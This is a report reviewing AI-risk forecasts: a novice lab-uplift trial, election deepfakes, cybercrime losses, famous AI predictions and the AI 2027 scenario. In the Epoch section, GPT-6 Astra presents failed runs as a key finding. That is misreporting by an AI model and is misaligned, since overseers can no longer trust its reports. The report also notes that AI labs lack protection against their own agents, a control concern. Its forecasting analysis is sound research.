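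None of the epidemic forecasts can be scored before 2028. The 1.5% was the experts' median forecast for 2028 if AI matched the virologists in a test in early 2026, and AI did so almost a year before that. If the experts had meant their answers literally, the median forecast should have risen fivefold.

Later forecasts were much lower. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people after August 2025, and the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although their question was slightly broader. The two surveys used different samples, so they don't prove that anyone changed their mind. But experts who imagined the test result in advance may have pictured AI giving attackers real help, and the actual score may have looked less alarming.

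### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site tested that kind of help directly in a trial with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. Active Site then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

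The models included o3, which had matched the virologists months before, and they ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. People who dropped out counted as failures.

Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts of both figures before anyone knew the results.

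| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. For the group with AI, the superforecasters overestimated by 11 percentage points and the virologists by 35. Perhaps the virologists, who knew the work best, had forgotten how hard it is to learn. But the groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

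As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the domain experts expected more from AI than the superforecasters did. Their higher expectations had made them more accurate about benchmarks, but made them less accurate about laboratory results.

Hong and colleagues made the same mistake as the forecasters when they designed the trial. They chose the number of participants by assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it.

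### What nine successes can show

The comparison between the groups is weak because there were only nine successes across both. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from the 6.6% rate without AI to about 12.4%. So even if AI had nearly doubled the number of people who finished, the trial probably would not have detected it.

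Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts imply a ratio of about 2.3, which is inside the interval, so the forecasters could still be right about how many times more likely a novice is to succeed with AI than without it.

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. If each person in the AI group had had a 27% chance of succeeding, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. With the superforecasters' estimate of 16%, it would be about 1 in 280.

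Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped novices get a little further, but seldom helped them finish within eight weeks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in keeping human cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had higher completion rates on 21 of them. Combining all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

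The virologists did surprisingly well on this measure. Their forecasts were much too high in both groups, but the implied ratio of 1.3 was closer to the estimate of 1.4 than the superforecasters' ratio of 2.0 was.

A model can score high on a benchmark and still have only a small effect in the laboratory. Virologists wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what to do with one's hands. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. By the end, the AI group had become less convinced that AI was helping them, and the other group more convinced that it would have helped.

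AI's effect looks far larger on tasks that require only a computer. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on various computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Using that figure to predict success in a laboratory would repeat the forecasters' mistake.

### How the trial changed forecasts of an epidemic

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the results and asked again about the risk of an epidemic in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

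This was a small change, given that the median forecast for success with AI had been five times too high, but it was probably reasonable. The trial used models from 2025, while the forecast was for 2028, and an attacker needs much more than the ability to complete three laboratory tasks. The question also counted accidents and attacks that didn't involve AI, and the trial gave no reason to lower estimates of those.

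The forecasters also said how they would respond to different results. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median forecast of an epidemic would be 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Recording these numbers in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later, though what happened to the 1.5% forecast suggests that people may not keep to them.

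Before the results came out, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower afterwards, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so some of the agreement may have come from copying the group. They could also all be wrong.

### Would the models of 2026 help more?

Some people took the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the main obstacle for a novice. Others thought the models hadn't been good enough. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND that supports the second explanation, at least for part of the work.

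The DNA-assembly task begins with a choice of materials and method, which participants can make at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials requested the right ones. Only 12 people finished the task, so it looked as though most had failed at the laboratory work. But the laboratory notebooks showed that many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method.

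This left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had made the right choice. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well were probably more careful in the laboratory too. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

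The chat transcripts showed that the AI models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and that they handled badly written prompts much worse. This is good evidence that the advice has improved. But the reanalysis included no new laboratory work, so only another trial could show how many more novices would succeed with the improved advice.

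Findings about what AI models can't do tend to go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimated that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared by September 2026 and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as inventing references or miscounting letters.

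Physical work may be slower to change. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. These are trained scientists, so beginners asking poor questions can't fully explain the gap.

The forecasters expected little improvement. After seeing the 2025 results, their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% for a repeat in 2030. The middle half of their 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Their 2025 forecasts had been much too high, and they may have overcorrected by staying very close to the last result while the models were improving quickly.

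The trial's most useful evidence about today's risk concerns benchmarks. A model that matched top virologists on a written test didn't enable many novices to finish the work, so anyone who predicts a large effect from a test score now has to explain why the next model will be different. The trial is much weaker evidence that novices would still fail with the models of late 2026. Active Site didn't study trained biologists, so the trial also doesn't show how much AI helps them.

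The conditions differed from those of a real attack in ways that could make the result either too worrying or too reassuring. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find, and split the work into separate tasks. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and spend more time learning to use the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

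One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up. The author suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release.

### AI fakes in elections

Before the 2024 US presidential election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and fabricated evidence of fraud. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the election was supposed to be the "first AI election". US intelligence officials also reported that foreign influence operations were experimenting with AI.

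The predicted large numbers of AI-made political fakes did not appear in 2024, at least in paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements, put spending on AI-made ones at $50,000 for the whole 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). This figure excludes anything people posted on social media for free, so it doesn't measure how many fakes voters saw.

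The 2026 midterms were very different. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that, by early September, the project had found at least 164 ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. By mid-October it had found 220, with spending of $137 million, which it thought was "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put spending at $187 million and reported that groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the ads.

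Campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much on AI-made ads as in 2024. The total covers what they paid to show the ads, and they might otherwise have spent much of it on ordinary ones. It also includes ads that used AI only for enhancement, which may not have deceived anybody. But many viewers would have had no way to know that AI was involved. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

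Foreign operations also took place, on a smaller scale. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes that case and tests of chatbots by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. The chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves.

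People who predicted a wave of AI-made political content in 2024 seem to have been right that its use would grow, but one election too early, if advertising is a fair guide. The technology was already good enough to worry experts in 2024, but campaigns still had to decide to use it. There may be similar delays between a capability and its misuse in other fields, though two elections are too few to estimate how long they last.

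These figures don't show whether the predicted harm arrived. The warnings were that voters would be misled and elections would lose their legitimacy, but the figures measure how much material campaigns bought and how easily chatbots produce or detect it. All of them could be accurate even if the fakes didn't change a single result. To find out whether they did, researchers would need to know who saw the fakes, who believed them, and how many of those people voted differently as a result.

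### Cybercrime losses

Cybercrime forecasts are easier to score because there is an official yearly figure for losses. US victims and businesses reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about double the $10.3 billion reported in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. That report covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

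The increase fits the prediction that AI would make cybercrime worse but doesn't confirm it. Criminals were stealing money online long before chatbots existed, and the total doesn't separate crimes that used AI from crimes that didn't. The total also depends on how many victims report to the FBI.

The institute asked the panel for two sets of forecasts. One assumed slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI only a capable assistant to human workers. The other assumed rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The last column below shows projected losses if they kept growing at the average rate from 2022 to 2025, about 27% a year.

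| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress | 2022–2025 growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

By 2031, the experts expect losses to be 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Many think deception will be the main cause, because AI makes it easier to choose victims, write personal messages and fake a voice or face. Those who predict high losses argue that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, and that old computer systems and human habits will remain easy targets.

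Even if AI progresses so rapidly that it can outperform the best people, the experts' median forecast for 2031 is below the simple trend, with losses growing by only about 12% a year between 2028 and 2031. They may be right, since losses can't grow by 27% a year forever and banks will respond. But forecasters who expected AI progress to return to a slower pace have often been wrong, and these forecasts may turn out too low for a similar reason. The experts allow for this by giving a one-in-four chance that losses reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if progress is rapid.

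The FBI's total for 2026 will be the first check on these numbers, but a weak one, because the two forecasts for that year are only $6 billion apart. Nobody will know until 2030 which description of AI progress was more accurate.

### Harm forecasts that are still open

In the same survey, the institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% from experts, 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public. The experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

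Multiplying these medians gives rough forecasts for the nearer dates of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and about 18% and 35% for superforecasters. The experts' figures imply a yearly risk of 3% to 5% through 2050, with no clear upward trend. This is a little surprising, because the experts expect AI to become much more capable and widespread. They might expect safeguards to improve at the same pace, or they might not have thought about the yearly risk.

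Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Biological attacks, which have received much of the research on AI misuse, are only one part of the deliberate-use category.

A single train crash can kill 50 people, while few disasters of any kind cause $100 billion of damage, so the death threshold is likely to be met first. Forecasters will then argue about what "AI-driven" means. For example, if a military commander approves a target that software suggested and the strike kills 50 people, they could reasonably disagree about whether AI drove the event.

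Governments might also step in before a disaster. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't resolve the forecast, because Anthropic had already released both models.

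A few years without such a disaster would be only weak evidence against the experts' view. They gave about an 84% chance of reaching 2031 without one, so that outcome would favour someone who thought it impossible by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A disaster before 2031 would be much stronger evidence for the experts' view, provided people could agree that AI had caused it.

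## How have confident short-term predictions by well-known people turned out?

Most well-known dated predictions about AI have missed their deadlines. Company leaders usually expected too much too soon, while some prominent sceptics dismissed advances that arrived within a year or two. A missed prediction may be late, meaning the event happens after the deadline, or wrong in kind, meaning the technology improves but the predicted consequence doesn't follow. Some predictions are too vague to score.

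### Early predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Both predictions, which are quoted on the website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), were wrong by decades. Simon and Allen Newell also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

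Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as other people's, which would suggest that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the timing.

That second finding came from a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The data had no column for whether someone was an expert, but it had one for how they reached their prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible answers. That label seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition, with no further argument. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted the 62 predictions with that label as coming from experts and the other 33 as coming from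 non-experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appeared in both groups.

Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation, researchers working specifically on AGI chose a date 10 to 25 years away 54% of the time, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups had different expectations, but this doesn't show that any of them was more accurate.

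### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

The number of US radiologists rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The site counts Hinton's prediction as a miss because AI hadn't displaced radiologists by 2021. But his sentence about deep learning was about how well software would do the work, which headcount doesn't measure. Software could beat radiologists at reading many kinds of scan while hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

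Hinton's advice was clearly bad, regardless of what the software could do. The US has a shortage of radiologists, which would be worse if medical schools had followed his advice. The prediction behind it was fundamentally wrong because it assumed that a profession disappears once a machine is better at its best-known task. The investor Vinod Khosla seems to have made a similar mistake in 2012. He predicted that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade, but the number of doctors grew.

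### AGI "next year" and agents at work

In May 2024, Elon Musk answered "Next year" when asked how long it would be until AGI, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). He also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Neither happened on time. In spring 2026, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was only about three hours.

Musk's prediction is harder to judge because "smarter than any human" could mean many things. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which no human had managed. But Naam's figures imply an 80% time horizon of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own research and 9 minutes for Google's. Someone could cite the Navier–Stokes result to argue that Musk's prediction came true less than a year late, or cite the short time horizons to argue that it is still wrong.

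Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more careful. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss, but the prediction was at least partly right.

Agents did start work in 2025, mostly as programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September. Agents that book trips or order food struggled to find users, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a McKinsey survey, the share of respondents from large organisations who said they were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. Among smaller organisations,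 it stayed at 22%.

There is less evidence for the claim about companies' output. OpenAI's own study of its business customers found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*. Revenue per employee is a crude measure because it varies so much between industries, but a large effect would probably still have shown up.

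### Ninety per cent of code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The deadline passed in September 2025 without AI writing 90% of the world's code, and the AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as a miss.

Amodei later said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. He qualified that claim when Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, pressed him. By January 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that AI wrote most of its code, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*. So perhaps the prediction came true a little late at Anthropic and was much too early for everyone else. Amodei could see how quickly programmers at his own company were adopting AI, and he may have assumed that other companies were close behind.

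### Does "six months" mean six to eighteen?

Todd suggests allowing up to three times as long as a company leader predicts, so a prediction of six months becomes six to 18 months. The table applies the same multiple to five predictions, including Anthropic's statement to the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027.

| Prediction | Made | Latest date given | Three times as long | Position in December 2026 |
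|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AGI | May 2024 | End of 2025 | Early 2029 | Late |
| Altman: agents join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | First part happened; little evidence for the second |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | September 2026 | Close at Anthropic, but no evidence of it across the industry |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Early 2031 | Open |
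| Amodei: AI does most of software engineers' work | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | Open |

Only the prediction about code has reached its extended deadline. It probably came true by then if it was about code at leading AI companies, but not if it was about all code, so it only partly supports the rule. Todd also derived the rule from a review of 18 months of progress, which could not have shown a longer delay.

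The rule probably works best for predictions about what the newest models can do, since company leaders see those models early. They have no such advantage in predicting how fast other businesses will change. The rule is also less useful for longer predictions. Tripling six months gives a date that people can check soon, but tripling five years gives fifteen, which makes the original prediction not very informative.

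Anthropic's prediction about powerful AI will be easier to score than Musk's, because the company described a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this description specific enough to check and gives reasons to doubt the date. AI's results in mathematics make that part of the prediction look much better than it did in 2025, but Anthropic predicted the same level in most other fields too.

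### Entry-level office jobs

Amodei's best-known prediction about harm is his May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, so the prediction is still open.

News reports have made this prediction harder to score by changing its content. The headline of Ishtiaque (2026), *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, leaves out "entry-level", which makes the prediction far larger. The article's summary says that AI could "disrupt" half of entry-level jobs, which might mean only that the work changes. Three weeks later, Puri (2026), *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported that AI could replace "some" of these jobs, which is almost certain to come true. Both articles also give the five-year period without its starting date, so a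 new reader would count from November 2026 and get a deadline of late 2031.

The evidence so far doesn't show losses on the scale that Amodei described. US employers cited AI as a reason for about 55,000 layoffs in 2025, including 14,000 at Amazon and 4,000 in customer support at Salesforce, according to Zero Shot Press. That is roughly one in 3,000 American jobs. Companies may also cite AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he didn't see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Todd also found no large effect on employment in his October review of the evidence.

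Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treats McCrory's statement as a refutation. This is premature, because the prediction has almost four years left to run. National figures are also a poor way to detect an effect on entry-level workers. If entry-level office jobs made up 5% of employment and AI removed a tenth of them, total employment would fall by only 0.5%, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. Layoffs are no better as a measure, because a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off.

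Anthropic has since published scenarios for the US job market under three levels of disruption. In one, AI eliminates one in five white-collar jobs in four years (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*). A scenario shows what might happen under certain assumptions, so it should be scored as a prediction only if Anthropic also says how likely it is.

In 2020 the World Economic Forum predicted that automation would displace 85 million jobs by 2025. Despite its specific number, the prediction is too vague to score, even after the deadline. Employment statistics mostly record the net change after people have moved to other work, and they don't show which jobs disappeared because of automation.

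### Predictions that AI would get stuck

Sceptics have made confident predictions too. In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later. In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think the technology behind GPT-4 had reached a plateau, though he said he could be wrong. Models improved greatly over the next three years, as the rise in FrontierMath scores shows.

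Gates' prediction was wrong. Marcus' is harder to score, because he gave no test for whether deep learning had hit a wall. He mainly argued that making models larger wouldn't make them reliable or give them real understanding. Judging by Naam's figures, reliability is still a problem, and there is no agreed way to measure understanding. But the essay's title was badly wrong if it meant that progress was about to stop.

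Marcus was more specific in 2025. In July of that year Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would make major advances in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who predicted this. Most of the experts and forecasters in surveys did not predict it.

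Schmidt was clearly right, but one correct prediction is little evidence about his judgement in general. Schmidt, a technology investor, often makes optimistic predictions about AI. Someone who always expects rapid progress will be right whenever progress is rapid, as it was here.

Sceptical predictions can be as easy to check as optimistic ones if the forecaster names a task. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about what AI would still be unable to do by the end of that year. One, made with 80% confidence, was that no model would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training or extra help. In May Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, although it took months and about 112,000 steps. In June Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which is not far from a child's pace. That makes the prediction wrong, with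 a Brier score of 0.64.

### How accurate is AI 2027 so far?

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes month by month how AI might progress from 2025 to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) by the end of 2027. It includes many numbers so that people can check it later. It presents this path as the single most likely one, but considers slower progress more likely than faster progress.

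| Claim | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading US company's advantage over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
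| China's best models behind the leading US ones, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| China merges its AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

The results are summarised as a pace. If the scenario has something happening after six months and it takes eight, the pace is 75%. The scenario had the $500 billion valuation happening two months after publication, but it took six, so the pace was about 33%. The SWE-bench prediction was also much too fast. The best score started at 72%, and the scenario had it rising by 13 points in a few months, but it rose by only 2.5.

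In February 2026, the AI Futures Project put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may reflect events catching up with the scenario, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the update also changed which predictions it counted. It removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and some predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace.

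The averaging method also makes a large difference. In February the authors averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging by category was sensible because the authors care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies buy. But 58% and 84% are both defensible summaries of the same results, so critics and supporters can each quote the figure that suits them.

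The scenario's worst numerical error in August was predicting that far more people would worry about AI than the authors' chosen survey showed. Its description of AI automating much of the coding at leading companies in early 2026 was close to what happened, but its description of China in mid-2026 was mostly wrong. The authors also think Anthropic and OpenAI have worse security than the scenario's leading company, partly because neither company is protected against its own AI agents.

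One important score depends on how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. The scenario included an estimate of this, which its authors later decided was too high. Lowering it made progress since then look slow. One of them explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, that the low score mostly reflected this change and not slower growth. By November, the research speed-up looked ahead of schedule. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If that is right, Lifland and colleagues calculate, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. METR is very uncertain, though, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

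AI 2027 was graded by its own authors, but some of its critics agree that it has held up well. Before publication, the forecasting company FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario and concluded that AI would take longer to surpass human programmers. Its forecasters expected delays from research bottlenecks, companies' commercial priorities and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Naam disagrees about real research work, because the task lengths in AI 2027 are more than 110 times those measured for such work inside OpenAI and Google.

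A pace of 70% to 90% means that events took about 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as the scenario predicted. That is far better than the threefold delay in Todd's rule for company leaders. But the results so far cover only the first part of the scenario, when AI companies were growing and their models were getting better at coding. The scenario's most dramatic claims concern 2027 and later, and a good score on revenue in 2026 is weak evidence for them.

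### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Several websites now collect and grade public predictions about AI. The AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 predictions by September 2026, and only one, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. These results don't establish that famous people are wrong about AI 80% of the time.

The site's editors consider three of the six open predictions on track. If all three came true before any of the others were settled, the success rate would rise from one in five to four in eight. The boldest predictions tend to have the shortest deadlines, so they fail first. A prediction of AGI by 2025 was judged false in January 2026, while one for 2029 can't fail until 2030.

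People also remember some predictions better than others. Suppose equal numbers of predictions come true and fail, but the failures are four times as likely to be listed because they are funnier or more embarrassing. Only 20% of the listed predictions would be correct, the same as the Ledger's current score. The bias starts before anyone makes a list. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

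The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions is the most selective source, because its only categories are "falsified" and "open", with none for predictions that came true. Some of its entries were never clear predictions with a deadline. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate most mental tasks that take less than a second "either now or in the near future". The Archive gave this a deadline of 2021 and marked it as false. It also marked as false a 1965 prediction by the mathematician I. J. Good that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" by 2000. That could mean a probability of 51%, and someone who gives predictions a 51% chance expects almost half of them to be wrong.

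Most of these sites also score a prediction that comes true slightly late the same as one that never comes true. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) marks a prediction wrong if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, though the editors add a note if there has been substantial progress. This is a reasonable way to score deadlines, but a count of failures doesn't show whether a risk came a month late or never came, which someone preparing for it needs to know.

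Reviewers sometimes judge a prediction before its deadline. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?*, a review written before April 2026, called this his clearest miss because the best figure at the time was $60 billion. A reader objected that $60 billion was within a factor of two of the prediction, with months still to go. By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning $100 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. The prediction still failed if it meant a single company, but it was much closer than the review suggested.

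A fairer record would include every checkable prediction a person made over a given period and show how late each one was. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), another site that scores forecasts, comes closer, with 22 predictions each from Aschenbrenner and the researcher Carl Shulman, and 12 from Cotra. Someone still had to decide which of their statements counted as predictions.

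## Does knowing what AI can do now tell us how things will turn out?

Knowing what AI can do now tells us fairly little about how things will turn out. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on what it becomes capable of, who uses it, whether they misuse it or lose control of it, and how society responds. Researchers can test AI's present abilities, though not very precisely, but have no comparable test for the rest. This may be why, as Sarma and colleagues note, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

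### Measuring the present

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how useful AI is in ordinary office work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to AI. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

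This doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

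In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported Epoch AI's results for newer models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Those two roughly tie on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the office tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference that someone who knew only their benchmark scores would have missed.

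Epoch AI's Hong and colleagues think benchmarks misrepresent real work partly because researchers choose tasks that are easy to grade. Their own test covers only a few tasks at one research organisation, and its results may soon be out of date. Epoch AI had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

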